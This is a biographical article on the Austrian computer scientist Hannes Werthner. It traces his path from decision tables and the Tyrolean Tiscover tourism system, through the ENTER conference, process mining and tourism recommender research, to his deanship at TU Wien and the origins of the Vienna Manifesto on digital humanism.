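# Hannes Werthner: from tourism informatics to digital humanism

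## Training in Vienna and the first tourism systems, 1973 to 1999

Hannes Werthner, born in 1954, is an Austrian computer scientist and a retired professor of TU Wien, Vienna's university of technology, where he was dean of the Faculty of Informatics from 2016 to 2019. *Hannes Werthner*, a short biography from CAIML, the university's centre for AI, lists his fields as e-commerce, tourism, recommender systems and network analysis. It also counts him among the key people of digital humanism, a movement that takes human rights as the standard for technology. Research on tourism could lead to that cause because airlines were selling seats through computer networks by the 1970s. People who studied the travel trade saw early how an online intermediary can come to stand between buyers and sellers and how software can steer what people choose, both of which are now central to arguments about AI and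 society.

Informatics is Werthner's preferred name for computer science. He follows the Norwegian computer scientist Kristen Nygaard, who defined it as the science of information processes in artefacts, society and nature, so the subject includes a program's social effects as well as the program itself. E-tourism is both the use of information technology in travel and tourism and the research on that use. In an electronic market, buyers and sellers find each other, agree on terms and trade over a computer network. A platform is an online system, run by one company, through which other parties deal with each other. It becomes more valuable as more of them join. A destination system is the shared online information and booking system for the hotels and other suppliers of one region. Recommender systems, which Werthner took up later, are programs that select items for a user by estimating what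 that user will want.

### Punch cards, decision tables and first posts

Werthner began his studies in 1973–74, in a class of perhaps a hundred. His friends and family did not understand what the subject was, he told Wiesinger in the interview *TU Wien Should Have a Philosophy Department*. Students had no terminals. They fed punch cards into a reader, with one line of the program on each card, and came back hours later for the result or a long error report. His master's thesis, programmed in ALGOL 68, filled a large box of these cards. The box once fell, and he needed a whole day to put the program right.

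The thesis dealt with consistency and contradiction in decision tables. Each column of such a table is a rule. The upper rows hold the conditions, the bottom row holds the action, and a dash means that the condition does not matter. An invented hotel tariff with two rules is enough to show the problem:

| | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the guest book at least 30 days ahead? | yes | – |
| Does the guest stay one night only? | – | yes |
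| Price | 10% discount | no discount |

Each rule is sensible alone, but a guest who books a single night two months ahead meets both, so the clerk must both give and refuse the discount. Two rules contradict each other when some combination of answers satisfies both but their actions are incompatible. A program can find such pairs by looking for a condition that must be true for one rule and false for the other. If there is one, no guest can fall under both rules. Otherwise, provided the conditions are independent, the rules overlap and the program has to compare their actions. The tariff also has a gap, since neither rule sets a price for someone who books a full week ten days ahead. These faults are easy to see with two conditions, but *n* yes-or-no conditions produce 2ⁿ cases, more than a thousand for *n* = 10, which is too many to check by hand.

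Werthner wrote his doctorate in the late 1970s at a terminal and at first found it hard to imagine working directly with an operating system. In the 1980s he was a postdoctoral researcher at the Politecnico di Milano, where he first made real use of the internet, to e-mail friends and colleagues.

Werthner probably took both his degrees at TU Wien, though the evidence is indirect. EconBiz's *Hannes Werthner*, which draws on German National Library data, gives his titles as Dipl.-Ing. and Dr. techn., which are typical of an Austrian technical university, and lists TU Wien first among his affiliations. TU Wien conferred the same two titles in computer science on a contemporary in 1979 and 1981, according to the curriculum vitae in TU Wien's *Tabular Bio*. Werthner did tell Aichinger-Fankhauser, in *Where did we go?*, that he and Gerti Kappel, his successor as dean, "both came from the University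 of Vienna". He was probably referring to their first jobs, because he went on to say that they had both applied for the same post there and that Kappel got it.

The dates of Werthner's posts are also incomplete. *Information and Communications Technologies in Tourism*, the proceedings edited by Schertler, Schmid and colleagues (1994), lists him at the University of Vienna's institute for statistics, operations research and computer methods. He was still there when Klein, Schmid and colleagues edited a later volume in the series, *Information and Communication Technologies in Tourism*. Accounts differ on when he was at Innsbruck. Speaking to Aichinger-Fankhauser, Werthner named Milan, Innsbruck and the Vienna University of Economics and Business, in that order, but the library data list Innsbruck after the business university and Trento. Neither list has dates. If the library's order is chronological,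 he became a professor at Innsbruck shortly before taking his TU Wien chair in 2006, long after he had begun working in Tyrol.

Kappel also recalls that in the 1980s informatics in Vienna was short of computers and posts, and students and staff were protesting. In those years she and Werthner organised what she calls the first seminar on informatics and society, and on informatics and women, with strong support from the computer scientist A Min Tjoa, whose group she had joined. Her account is modest evidence, since she gave it decades later and mentioned neither a year nor a programme. Still, it suggests that Werthner was interested in the social side of computing at about the time he began working on tourism, well before any large online platform existed.

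His own research stayed technical. *Qualitative Reasoning* (Werthner, 1994) surveyed a branch of AI that models changing systems about which little information is available. Such a program uses directions of change instead of quantities. For example, it can infer that the water level in a tank will rise if more water flows in than out, without using exact amounts. By his own description, Werthner came from mathematics, statistics and simulation, and got into web technology through tourism.

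### Tourism as an information business

That move began in 1988, when Werthner became closely involved with a new information system in Tyrol. Frew, a later president of the field's research association, gives this date in the history *ENTER and IFITT*. Tourism drew computer scientists because sellers can provide only information before departure, such as descriptions, prices, free dates and a confirmation. Travellers pay for a hotel room without having slept in it and cannot return the week if the weather is bad. "Our vision was that tourism is information business", Werthner told Kwon and Koo (2021) in *TechTalk with Dr. Hannes Werthner*. Walter Schertler, a professor of tourism management at Trier, gave a paper in 1994 with almost the same words in its title. The argument explains why travel suits computer networks, but it also applies to insurance and concert tickets.

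The practical aim was to let hotels and guests contact each other directly. Tour operators dominated the trade in the early 1990s, and hotels had difficulty reaching their own customers. The big airlines ran sophisticated worldwide reservation systems, but Schertler and colleagues complained that these had developed around business travellers and that their information was too poor and selective to promote a whole region.

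### Tiscover

Tyrol built its tourism information system with public money. In *Tiscover AG*, the Landesrechnungshof (2004), the province's court of audit, traced the investment back to 1988. In 1991 Tirol Werbung, the provincial tourist board, moved the project into a wholly owned subsidiary, TIS GmbH, with Arno Ebner as managing director. The company was to develop and sell information, communication and sales systems to benefit Tyrolean tourism. At first it reinvested its earnings in technology and marketing rather than trying to maximise profit. Between 1992 and 1997 a provincial fund spent about €230,000 on connecting local tourist associations, covering 30 to 40 per cent of costs such as modems. In 1995 the fund paid €89,000 to equip information points at Innsbruck airport, at border crossings and on motorways.

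Tiscover and the auditors disagreed about how much the company had depended on public money. Tiscover put all public funding at about 4 per cent of its turnover from 1991 to 2004, with only 1.5 per cent from Tyrol. The auditors rejected the comparison with fourteen years of turnover and insisted that the sums were considerable. They also counted support from Tirol Werbung itself, which a percentage based on direct grants does not include.

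The system went onto the web in 1995 as TIS@WEB, which Tirol Werbung's *A journey into the past of the provincial tourism organisation* describes as one of the first tourism sites in the world. The FAW, an institute in Linz, did the technical work on the later web version, TIScover, which at one point ran in five Austrian provinces, according to JKU's project record *TIScover*. *Beyond Traditional Tourism Information Systems* describes how local suppliers maintained their own entries in the database over an extranet, a closed network for partners, which kept the content complete and current. A hotel or tourist office entered its details once, and the system passed them on to websites, call centres and public terminals.

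Werthner told Reisinger (2024), in *Digital Humanism*, that he "co-founded and set up Tiscover", and described it as a very early platform idea. But according to the audit, Tirol Werbung was the sole owner in 1991, so he cannot have been a founding shareholder, and Ebner ran the firm. Frew says Werthner worked closely with the project from 1988, which fits both accounts if "co-founded" refers to the ideas and the early design. It is harder to say how much of the running system was his, given Linz's part in it.

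Tiscover is also a good test of Werthner's model of e-commerce, which divides a sale into four phases. In the information phase demand meets supply, and in the negotiation phase the parties agree on a price. In the settlement phase they exchange the goods, and in the after-sales phase the company tries to keep the customer. Werthner argued to Kwon and Koo that tourism has an advantage because customers travel to the product and experience it there, so e-tourism does not need the settlement phase.

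The claim holds for delivery but not for payment, which is also part of settlement. A guesthouse can sell to customers in Hamburg or Chicago without shipping anything, which helps to explain why travel was sold online so early. *Destination Management System*, a case study of Tiscover as it was around 2006, describes how payment worked. A hotel paid a yearly fee based on its number of beds, plus a commission on each successful online booking. In the study's example of an 8 per cent commission, Tiscover kept all of it if the guest booked on Tiscover's own portal, and split it equally with the regional tourist board if the guest booked on the board's site. Bookings on the hotel's own website carried no commission. Somebody therefore had to record where each booking began, confirm that it had gone through, and divide the money. The hotel also had to take the room off sale at once to avoid a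 double booking. Since guests pay for something they have not seen, much of the risk also moves into the after-sales phase, when they find out whether the description was true.

The same case study has figures from Bournemouth, an English seaside resort that adopted Tiscover in 2004. Its online bookings rose from £17,784 between April and October 2003 to £91,570 in the same months of 2004. Over-the-counter bookings fell from £239,966 to £132,900, so the total dropped by about 13 per cent, in a season when visitor numbers fell by 10 per cent. The system therefore seems to have moved existing trade online rather than bringing in new trade, at least in its first summer.

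TIS GmbH turned its business into a public limited company, Tiscover AG, in 2000 to raise capital for expansion abroad. By 2006 it had more than 2,000 tourist organisations as customers and led the world market in destination systems. HRS, a hotel booking company from Cologne, took it over in 2008. Part of the business survived, though Tyrol no longer owned it, so Werthner's summary to Reisinger that Tiscover "was then sold and disappeared" is a little too bleak. In October 2015, HRS Destination Solutions (2015), an Innsbruck firm that had traded as Tiscover Destination Marketing, announced in a press release that it had built the Austrian national tourist office's new website, with 26 country portals in 20 languages.

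### ENTER and IFITT

While the Tyrolean system was growing, Werthner looked for other people working on the same problems. In 1992 he went to a conference on information technology in tourism in Perugia, which was mostly local, with a few guests from the airline reservation business. According to Frew, Werthner had the idea for a yearly conference there. Andreas Braun and Arno Ebner of Tirol Werbung provided money and contacts, the Innsbruck congress centre charged low fees, and an assistant at the centre suggested naming the event after the Enter key. Werthner organised the first ENTER with Schertler, Tjoa and Beat Schmid of St. Gallen, who led research on electronic markets. It took place in Innsbruck from 12 to 14 January 1994.

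The computer science bibliography dblp lists 41 papers in the *ENTER 1994* proceedings, which open with Schmid's paper on electronic markets in tourism. Ebner presented the Tyrolean system. Others described an expert system for forecasting avalanches and a travel adviser made up of several cooperating programs, and two authors asked whether virtual reality could replace tourism altogether. Werthner remembers that Larry Press, from Los Angeles, spoke of digital agents, programs that would act as copies of ourselves in the digital world. He recalls that the audience considered such talk "absolute nonsense". One invited speaker, from the holiday-home company Interhome, was so annoyed by the talks on electronic markets that he left without giving his own.

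This account rests on the organisers' memory, and Frew heard about the walkout from Werthner. Werthner later added that nearly all the expectations had come true. The bibliography lists Schmid's paper but none by Press, though Press could have spoken without submitting one. The hostility cannot have been general, because the provincial tourist board helped pay for the meeting, the governor of Tyrol supported it, and some attendees quit their jobs afterwards and founded start-ups.

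After three years in Innsbruck, the conference moved to Edinburgh in 1997. Werthner had concluded that a small group could no longer control the undertaking and that it should be open and democratic. A public meeting after the Edinburgh conference therefore founded the International Federation for IT and Travel & Tourism (IFITT), again with financial help from Tyrol. The meeting elected a board of eight, with Werthner as president and Josef Margreiter of Tirol Werbung as vice-president. The other members were Schertler, Kari Anonsen, Dimitrios Buhalis, Roger Carter, Peter Dennis and John Rafferty. IFITT aimed to bring researchers together with the tourism and computer industries, mainly by running ENTER. Werthner was president until 2000. Around then, Frew notes, the conference's emphasis was shifting from computer science towards tourism management and social science.

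IFITT has given a lifetime achievement award in Werthner's name since 2011, according to the biography in TU Wien DIGHUM's *Hannes Werthner*. The ENTER conference still takes place every year, and IFITT's *ENTER* announces the next one for Madrid in January 2027.

### The destination as a system of firms

Business and management scholars wrote most of the books on e-tourism in the 1990s. Werthner thought these books started in the wrong place, because one has to understand the electronic world before one can say much about e-tourism. In response, he wrote *Information Technology and Tourism: A Challenging Relationship* (Werthner and Klein, 1999) with Stefan Klein, an information systems researcher who had also spoken at the first ENTER. The 323-page book concentrates on the processes and information systems that connect organisations.

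A week in the Alps involves a railway, a hotel, restaurants, a ski lift and perhaps a museum. The tourist judges them as one holiday, though no single firm produces it. A hotel with excellent software can still lose a guest because nobody told its staff that the last bus's timetable had changed. Werthner and his co-author therefore took a "system's point of view", as he put it to Kwon and Koo, and treated each destination as an aggregation of individual enterprises.

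Computer scientists have long compared centralised with decentralised systems, and their work was useful here. If one central office manages all the data, entries are uniform, but the office becomes a bottleneck and its information goes out of date. Suppliers who manage their own data can keep it current, but they need common formats before anyone can search across them. In Werthner's view, the better arrangement depends on the circumstances. Tiscover combined the two in a common database that local suppliers kept up to date.

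The comparison is imperfect because a computer system usually has an owner who can decide its architecture, whereas the hotels in a valley are independent and compete for the same guests. Coordinating them requires someone with the authority to choose how to do it and the money to pay for it. In Tyrol, the province had both. Werthner told Reisinger that many e-commerce projects elsewhere in Europe stalled because local, regional and national interests conflicted.

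## Research on e-commerce and recommender systems, 2000 to 2020

In 2000, the year his presidency of IFITT ended, Werthner founded the E-Commerce Competence Center (EC3) in Vienna with universities and Austrian companies, as he told Aichinger-Fankhauser. Its members were four university institutes and ten firms, according to TU Wien Informatics' *Kompetenzzentrum E-Commerce Competence Center (EC3)* (2014). In *ec3*, Froeschl describes it as a public-private partnership meant to bring academic knowledge into business practice. Its initial term was four years, with an option to extend to seven if it succeeded. EC3 ran until 2008, so its partners evidently considered it a success.

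In 2004 a spin-off company, EC3 Networks, began to sell the centre's results. Its core business was tourism portals. Digital Meets Culture's *EC3 Networks* lists a national portal for Finland and a "Picture Profiler" among the company's projects.

Werthner became professor of e-commerce at TU Wien in 2006. According to Digital Meets Culture's *TU-Wien*, his Electronic Commerce Group had two research streams, one on trade between businesses.

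### Reconstructing processes from business messages

For decades companies have sent each other orders, delivery schedules and invoices as standard electronic messages, a practice called electronic data interchange (EDI). These messages usually have no label for the transaction they belong to, so a firm can hold thousands of them and still not know how its dealings with customers actually run. *Process mining for electronic data interchange* (Engel, Krathu and colleagues, 2011) proposed reconstructing these dealings with process mining, which derives a flow chart from a log of events. Until then, researchers had mostly used process mining inside single organisations. Werthner and Wil van der Aalst, a process-mining researcher from Eindhoven, were among the co-authors. The Vienna Science and Technology Fund (WWTF), which funded the project, lists Marco Zapletal of TU Wien as its principal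 investigator.

The program first has to group the messages that belong together. If an order and an invoice contain the same order number, they are part of one transaction. Sometimes the same number appears in two differently named fields, such as an order number in one message and a shipment number in another, and the program has to treat those fields as one. It can also link messages in a chain, so if an invoice shares an order number with the order and a shipment number with the customer's receipt, all three go in one group. Once the messages in each group are in chronological order, a mining program looks for the flow chart that best fits the groups.

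For the test case in *Mining Inter-Organizational Business Process Models from EDI Messages* by Engel, van der Aalst and colleagues (2012), an automotive supplier provided 410 messages it had received in about two months. Two fields were enough to sort 382 of them into 39 groups. The other 28 were free-text notes about system maintenance. The resulting chart had two separate parts. In one, customers placed orders and then changed them repeatedly. In the other, they sent forecasts, just-in-time delivery requests and confirmations of receipt in a continuous loop.

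The company confirmed that the delivery loop existed, but the chart had its messages in the wrong sequence and did not link ordering to delivery. Engel and colleagues suspected gaps in the data, and the set did contain 28 changes to orders but only two orders. The method therefore found the right activities but did not reliably find their sequence. The company also told the researchers that it processed only the forecasts and delivery requests.

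For *Analyzing Inter-organizational Business Processes* (2015), Engel, Krathu and colleagues obtained a larger set of 4,518 messages from a German consumer goods manufacturer. They followed each ordered item separately, which gave 21,215 cases. Only 4,751 of these contained an order, a delivery and an invoice, and they came from four customers. For these complete cases, the researchers could define performance measures, such as the number of late deliveries, by comparing the customer's requested date with the delivery date on the invoice.

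This work is a long way from holidays, but here too, as in Tyrol, none of the independent firms involved sees the whole.

### Why trips are hard to recommend

The group returned to tourism through its work on recommender systems. By 2015 it was prominent enough in recommender systems research to organise the field's main international conference, held in Vienna that September (Electronic Commerce Group, 2015).

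Werthner explained the two basic types of recommender system to Kwon and Koo. Collaborative filtering recommends products liked by people who bought the same things as the customer. A content-based system recommends products whose features match the customer's interests.

Collaborative filtering recommends products using only a table of who bought or rated what. If Anna and Ben gave the same marks to twelve films and Ben loved a thirteenth, the program can suggest it to Anna without any data on its genre. But the table has to be reasonably full, and it has no entries for new users or new products, which researchers call the cold-start problem. A content-based system can recommend a product that nobody has bought, if someone has described both the product and the customer in comparable terms.

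Recommender systems have little data on each person's travel. In *Eliciting Touristic Profiles* (Sertkan, Neidhardt and Werthner, 2020), 62 per cent of the 81 participants travelled for pleasure one to three times a year. Ten years of holidays may produce less data than a weekend of listening to music. Data from old trips can also mislead, because someone who chose nightclubs at 25 may want a quiet beach at 35.

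Trips are also hard to recommend because each is a bundle of services and much of its value is emotional. For these reasons, Sertkan (2025), in *Leveraging the Subtle*, a dissertation that Werthner supervised, argues for content-based and knowledge-based methods in tourism. Because mistakes are expensive, travellers are also more willing to answer questions before getting recommendations. But many cannot say what they want, particularly at the start, when they have not chosen between mountains and sea.

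Trust was another reason Werthner wanted more than purchase statistics. He told Kwon and Koo that it was the essence of a recommender, and proposed combining statistical forecasts with a logical part that could explain them. An explanation such as "people like you went there" gives no information about the place.

### The Seven-Factor Model

A content-based travel recommender needs to describe travellers and trips in the same terms. Sociologists and tourism researchers had long sorted tourists into types. Cohen distinguished four, from the organised mass tourist to the drifter, and Pearce extended the list to 15. Yiannakis and Gibson identified 17 roles among leisure travellers. Neidhardt, Werthner and their co-authors combined these roles with the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The roles represent what a person currently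 wants from a trip, while the traits represent longer-lasting tendencies.

That makes 22 dimensions, many of which overlap. Factor analysis reduces them by looking at which answers to a questionnaire rise and fall together. It approximates each of the 22 scores as a weighted sum of a few underlying factors:

*xⱼ ≈ λⱼ₁f₁ + λⱼ₂f₂ + … + λⱼ₇f₇*, for *j* = 1 to 22

Here *xⱼ* is a person's score on one of the original dimensions, the *f*s are that person's seven factor scores, and the weights *λ* are the same for everybody. If people who love the sun also tend to score high on neuroticism, both dimensions get large weights on the same factor. The model's first factor combines these two dimensions.

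| Factor | A person with a high score |
|---|---|
| Sun & Chill-Out | is rather neurotic, likes warmth and sunbathing, dislikes cold, rain and crowds |
| Knowledge & Travel | is open-minded and well organised, likes to learn and to travel in groups |
| Independence & History | cares about history, tradition and the meaning of life, avoids organised tours |
| Culture & Indulgence | is extroverted, likes culture, luxury, good food and wine |
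| Social & Sports | is active and open-minded, likes to meet locals, avoids heavily visited areas |
| Action & Fun | looks for thrills, parties and exclusive places, avoids quiet ones |
| Nature & Recreation | wants silence and escape from everyday life, avoids crowds and large cities |

A profile consists of seven scores between 0 and 1, so a person can score high on more than one type, such as both Nature & Recreation and Culture & Indulgence. Reducing 22 numbers to seven loses some detail.

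### From 63 pictures to any picture

In *A picture-based approach to recommender systems* (2015), Neidhardt, Seyfang and colleagues asked users to choose pictures instead of filling in a long personality questionnaire, which few travellers would complete before looking at hotels. *Photo-Based User Profiling for Tourism Recommender Systems* (2007) had already reported significant links between tourism photographs and types of tourist, based on an online survey.

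Sertkan describes how the later system was developed. Workshop participants related 102 travel pictures to the seven factors. The researchers then kept the 63 most informative pictures, judging by how users selected and ranked them. Travel experts connected the pictures to more than 10,000 places of interest and rated each place on the seven factors. The researchers used multiple regression, which estimates how much each of several inputs contributes to a result, to link a choice of pictures to a profile.

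A user picked three to seven of the 63 pictures with the next holiday in mind. The system calculated the user's seven scores and listed the places closest to them, using ordinary geometric distance:

*d* = √[(*u₁* − *p₁*)² + … + (*u₇* − *p₇*)²]

A traveller might score 0.9 on Nature & Recreation and 0.1 on Action & Fun, a quiet valley 0.8 and 0.2, and a party resort 0.2 and 0.8. If their other five scores are the same, the valley is at a distance of 0.14 from the traveller and the resort at 0.99, so the valley ranks first.

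Neidhardt and colleagues report that early users found the system inspiring and enjoyable. This is useful in a task that people tend to abandon, but it does not show that the profiles were right. The fixed set of 63 pictures also limited the preferences users could express. The places needed scores as well, and rating them by hand was slow. In *Pictures as a tool for matching tourist preferences with destinations*, Grossmann, Sertkan, Neidhardt and Werthner matched a product's descriptive attributes to the same pictures, then calculated its profile in the same way as a customer's. Sertkan also used regression to estimate destinations' scores from their attributes.

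In the 2020 study, Sertkan and colleagues removed the need for the fixed set by training seven image classifiers, one for each factor, starting from a neural network already trained to recognise objects in photographs. Each classifier estimates the probability that a picture expresses its factor, and this probability is the picture's score for that factor. The method can therefore score any photograph on all seven factors, whether a tourist or a tourist board took it.

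The program then combines the pictures into one profile. It can take a plain average, or give more weight to the pictures the user ranked higher. With *n* pictures, the weight of the picture at rank *r* is proportional to *n* − *r* + 1, so three pictures have weights of 3:2:1. Suppose the classifier for Nature & Recreation gives the first picture 0.9, the second 0.3 and the third 0.6. The plain average is (0.9 + 0.3 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.60. The ranked average is (3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.6) / 6 = 0.65. If the user had swapped the first and third pictures, the ranked average would fall to 0.55 and the plain average would stay the same.

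In January 2020, 81 people completed the test online. Each imagined a future holiday, uploaded three to seven pictures and ranked them. The program randomly assigned 41 participants a profile based on the plain average and 40 a profile based on the ranked average. Participants said whether their profile matched their preferences and could correct it with seven sliders.

Of the participants, 65 per cent were satisfied with their profile and 18 per cent disagreed with it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the program's scores differed from the corrected ones by a mean of 0.09 to 0.16, depending on which of the seven factors was scored. Participants rejected their score most often for Sun & Chill-Out, at 37 per cent. Most corrections were upwards, so the program tended to score people too low.

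Ranking the pictures did not significantly increase agreement, which averaged 2.70 with ranking and 2.68 without on a scale from 0 to 4. Half of the participants uploaded only three pictures, and only 21 per cent changed their initial order, so many rankings may have carried little information. With about 40 people in each group, the study could have detected only a large difference, of roughly half a point.

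The small errors are weaker evidence of accuracy than they seem, because the sliders began at the program's own scores and every slider a participant left alone counted as a perfect prediction. On average, participants moved three of the seven sliders, and about nine in ten moved at least one. The seven mean errors add up to about 0.74, so when participants moved a slider, they moved it by about a quarter of the scale. Some may also have left sliders alone because they were in a hurry or trusted the program.

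Sertkan and colleagues recruited participants at the ENTER conference, through mailing lists of tourism experts, on social media and among friends and colleagues. Most were between 25 and 44, and 87 per cent had a university degree. The trips were hypothetical, so a wrong profile had no consequences for participants. The researchers acknowledged both limits. They also left a comparison with other methods to future work, so it is hard to say whether people would have accepted an average profile just as readily. Sertkan later described this as an "extensive user study" that confirmed the method's effectiveness, which is too generous. The study showed that pictures can produce a profile many people recognise, a useful first step, but it did not test whether using pictures leads to better trips.

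Werthner's contribution is difficult to separate from his co-authors'. Neidhardt was first author of the 2015 paper, and Sertkan planned, carried out and wrote up the studies in the dissertation, including this one.

Travel companies have since begun building chatbots and virtual assistants into their booking sites and apps, Sertkan wrote in 2025, and are using customers' earlier trips and online behaviour to tailor suggestions. Travellers can now start with a vague wish and refine it in conversation, so there is less need for pictures as an alternative to a form. The cold-start problem has outlasted the system, though. Fink's 2025 TU Wien thesis, *Choice-Based Preference Elicitation to Reduce the Cold Start Problem*, which Neidhardt supervised, addresses it for an app that recommends leisure activities.

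### Fairness to places and to people

A recommender system also affects people who don't use it. When it sends tourists to one café, the café next door loses customers. Werthner co-wrote two papers on fairness in such systems, in 2019 and 2020. The first used data from the summer of 2019, after the April workshop that adopted the Vienna Manifesto, so it cannot have prompted the manifesto. Both may have come from the same concern.

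Weydemann, Sacharidis and Werthner (2019), in *Defining and Measuring Fairness in Location Recommendations*, began from the fact that fairness has several meanings. Their method compares two distributions. One, *Q*, records how often the software actually recommends each place or type of place. The other, *T*, is what a perfectly fair system would do, and the researcher has to choose it. The gap between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

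*D* = Σ *T(x)* log [*T(x)* / *Q(x)*]

The divergence is zero when the actual split of recommendations matches the intended one. If two museums should each get half of the recommendations but the software splits them 80 to 20, the divergence is 0.22, using natural logarithms. At 90 to 10, it is 0.51.

The paper tries three choices of *T*. Under the first, a system is fair if it recommends places in proportion to their existing popularity. Under the second, it is fair if it recommends the same places to every nationality. Under the third, it is fair if each nationality's recommendations have the same mix of restaurants, shops, museums and so on as that nationality's past visits.

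The data came from mobile hotspots that Austrian hotels lent to their guests. After cleaning, the data covered 1,418 walks by 539 users in Vienna, on a grid of squares about 230 metres wide. The researchers trained five types of recommender to suggest the next square and compared the results for guests from the United States, China and Russia. Matrix factorisation, a common form of collaborative filtering that represents users and places as short lists of numbers, stayed closest to existing popularity. Results varied least by nationality for matrix factorisation and a simple model of steps from one square to the next, though the margin was small. All five did well on the mix of places, and the most consistent was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each user's history. Weydemann and colleagues concluded that matrix factorisation and the autoencoder were generally fairer than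 the rest.

That ranking is tentative because the researchers simulated the recommendations instead of giving them to tourists. They assumed that the user always followed the last suggestion, and they did not measure how much fairness would reduce usefulness. The definitions matter more than the ranking because they can conflict. A program can measure how far recommendations are from each definition, but people have to decide which one is just. If Americans and Russians have visited different kinds of places, a system that recommends the same squares to both cannot also match the habits of each. A system that exactly copies existing popularity is fair under the first definition, but it doesn't help a good café that nobody has found yet.

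In the second paper, *Fairness and Diversity in Social-Based Recommender Systems* (2020), Sacharidis, Mukamakuza and Werthner studied recommenders that use friendships. Friends often have similar tastes, so these systems make the numerical descriptions of two friends more similar, which helps when one of them has rated very little. The researchers found that this effect was very strong between two users with few ratings, strong when only one had few, and moderate between two active users, so the descriptions of users with few ratings lost the most individuality.

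The paper also measures a social echo chamber. For each user, it takes the *k* most similar users and calculates what share belongs to the same community. If that share rises from, say, 40% to 70% once the system takes friendships into account, the user's recommendations depend more on the community and less on outsiders. Sacharidis and colleagues reduced this effect by allowing users to differ from the average member of their community. To make the system fairer, they applied the push only between active users. Neither change significantly reduced accuracy. However, one reason for using friendships was to help users with few ratings, and the second change could worsen their recommendations without noticeably affecting average accuracy.

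## Dean at TU Wien and the making of the Vienna Manifesto, 2016 to 2019

While his group was building recommender systems, Werthner also took on much of his faculty's administration. He was dean of academic affairs, first for business informatics and then for all degree programmes, before he became dean of the faculty in 2016. He told Aichinger-Fankhauser that anyone who wants to change the status quo has to accept such posts. He built several institutions there before he became dean.

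### New institutions at the faculty

The Vienna PhD School of Informatics opened in October 2009 with Werthner as director. Austrian doctoral students traditionally took few courses, whereas the school offered three years of full-time study in English and up to 15 scholarships a year. According to TU Wien Informatics' *Vienna PhD School of Informatics* (2009), the school aimed for at least 40 per cent of its students to be women and half to come from outside the German-speaking countries. The university, the City of Vienna and private sponsors paid for it.

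Calatrava and Werthner (2012) explained in *Vienna PhD School of Informatics* that applicants needed neither a topic nor a supervisor. Students took 39 credits of coursework, compared with 18 in the ordinary doctorate, including courses in the philosophy of science and research methods and at least one course outside their own research area. They presented a thesis proposal after the first year, and two of the three final examiners were external. By 2012 the school had 43 students, 17 visiting professors and two graduates, a small number of graduates for a three-year programme in its fourth year of operation. Calatrava and Werthner listed the programme's lack of a fourth year and the lack of lasting outside funding among the school's shortcomings.

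Werthner also launched the Informatics Innovation Center (i2c), according to a biographical note from the Kreisky Forum, a Viennese institute for political debate. Since 2012 the centre has trained students and staff to found companies and introduced them to investors and experienced founders. In 2014 he presented its design at a conference in Montreal with Birgit Hofreiter, who later headed the centre, and Erich Prem, who later wrote one of the fuller assessments of digital humanism. TU Wien reports that the centre ranked first in Austria and among the top 25 in Europe in the *Financial Times* ranking of European start-up hubs for 2026.

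The programme for refugees, Welcome.TU.code, began on 27 July 2015 with computer courses for minors who had reached Austria without their parents. Classes took up half of each day for two weeks, and about 40 young people had registered for the first round, according to FSINF's *Welcome.TU.code* (2015), an announcement from the informatics student council. Over the summer, about 20 students taught some 60 refugees. The faculty then made it a regular course, with levels from basic computer use to an introduction to programming. Musliu and Pichler (2019), in *Welcome.TU.code*, counted more than 400 refugees and 200 student teachers by 2019. They were modest about the wider benefits, listing "Society (hopefully)" last among the beneficiaries. Their figures measure attendance, not whether the courses helped anyone find work.

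They name Werthner as the initiator, but his own research group wrote in TU Wien's *Welcome.TU.code in the Communications of the ACM* that he "co-initiated" the project. The student council called the courses "ours", so the credit probably belongs to several people.

Werthner also set up an International Advisory Board, which evaluates the faculty and advises it on future directions. The board had members by 2016, the year he became dean, and its discussions later contributed to the manifesto.

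### The deanship

Werthner found "being a boss without being a boss" the hardest part of the job. A dean has to lead researchers who have a right to work independently, and a large university's administration further limits the dean's power. He described himself to Aichinger-Fankhauser as mainly a "sponsor pleaser" who went to great lengths to find money.

Werthner illustrated the effects of underfunding with an example from after his term as dean. Researchers at the faculty planned a programme in human-centred AI that needed one million euros a year, which he called "peanuts" by the standards of Stanford or MIT, but they could not get the money. Stanford, he said, then founded its own centre and became a world leader. But Stanford's centre opened in 2019, before the Viennese plan, which he dated to two years before an interview given in 2023 or later.

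He also had "many fights" as dean over cooperation between disciplines. The university did not accept his team's proposals for bridging professorships, posts connecting different fields, or for a joint innovation centre. Werthner puts this down to a lack of awareness of how much such cooperation matters. His opponents may simply have objected that a shared chair uses money a department could spend on its own subject. The university still got something like the joint centre. The i2c had begun opening its programmes to other faculties in 2015, according to LISAvienna, the city's life-science agency, and by 2021, renamed the Innovation Incubation Center, it served the whole university.

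### From automated decisions to a workshop

Werthner wrote *When Computers Decide* (Larus, Hankin and colleagues, 2018), a European report on machines that make decisions, with ten co-authors. Informatics Europe, an association of university departments, published it in March 2018 with the European policy committee of the ACM, the international society of computer scientists. *When Computers Decide* explains machine learning with the example of used cars. A program fits a line through the known prices and mileages of some cars, then uses the line to estimate the price of another car from its mileage. With more inputs, and with neural networks instead of a straight line, the same idea can produce a medical diagnosis or a recommendation to a judge, but no programmer has written down the rule that leads to the result.

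Unlike the decision tables in Werthner's master's thesis, where every rule is visible, a trained network has no list of rules to check. This makes it hard to explain a decision or to be confident about the next one.

The report makes ten recommendations. Larus and colleagues wanted a European agency to oversee automated decisions and a review of the blanket disclaimers that software companies use to avoid liability. They asked for more public research funding, so that knowledge about these systems would not depend on industry, and wanted all university students to learn what machine learning can do. The report is less clear on who should settle the ethical questions. It warns against "outsourcing" them to expert committees or industry, but also recommends national ethics committees. These positions are consistent only if the committees advise and the designers remain responsible.

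Computer scientists presented the recommendations in Brussels on 15 March 2018, with European Commission officials on the panel, according to ACM (2018). TU Wien Informatics' *When Computers Decide* (2018) reproduces the report's conclusion that the computing professions had an obligation to start a conversation among all the disciplines affected. The Vienna workshop started such a conversation thirteen months later. Larus also co-wrote the manifesto, so the report is at least a precursor, though Werthner did not mention it when he told Reisinger how the workshop came about.

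In that account he named the advisory board and a book. The board's computer scientists saw how much their field was changing the world and had "an uneasy feeling about it". They asked whether they bore some responsibility, and soon agreed that they needed other disciplines to answer the question. The book was *Digital Humanism* (2018) by the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin and the cultural scholar Nathalie Weidenfeld. It discusses the ethics of AI and the limits of computing, partly through films.

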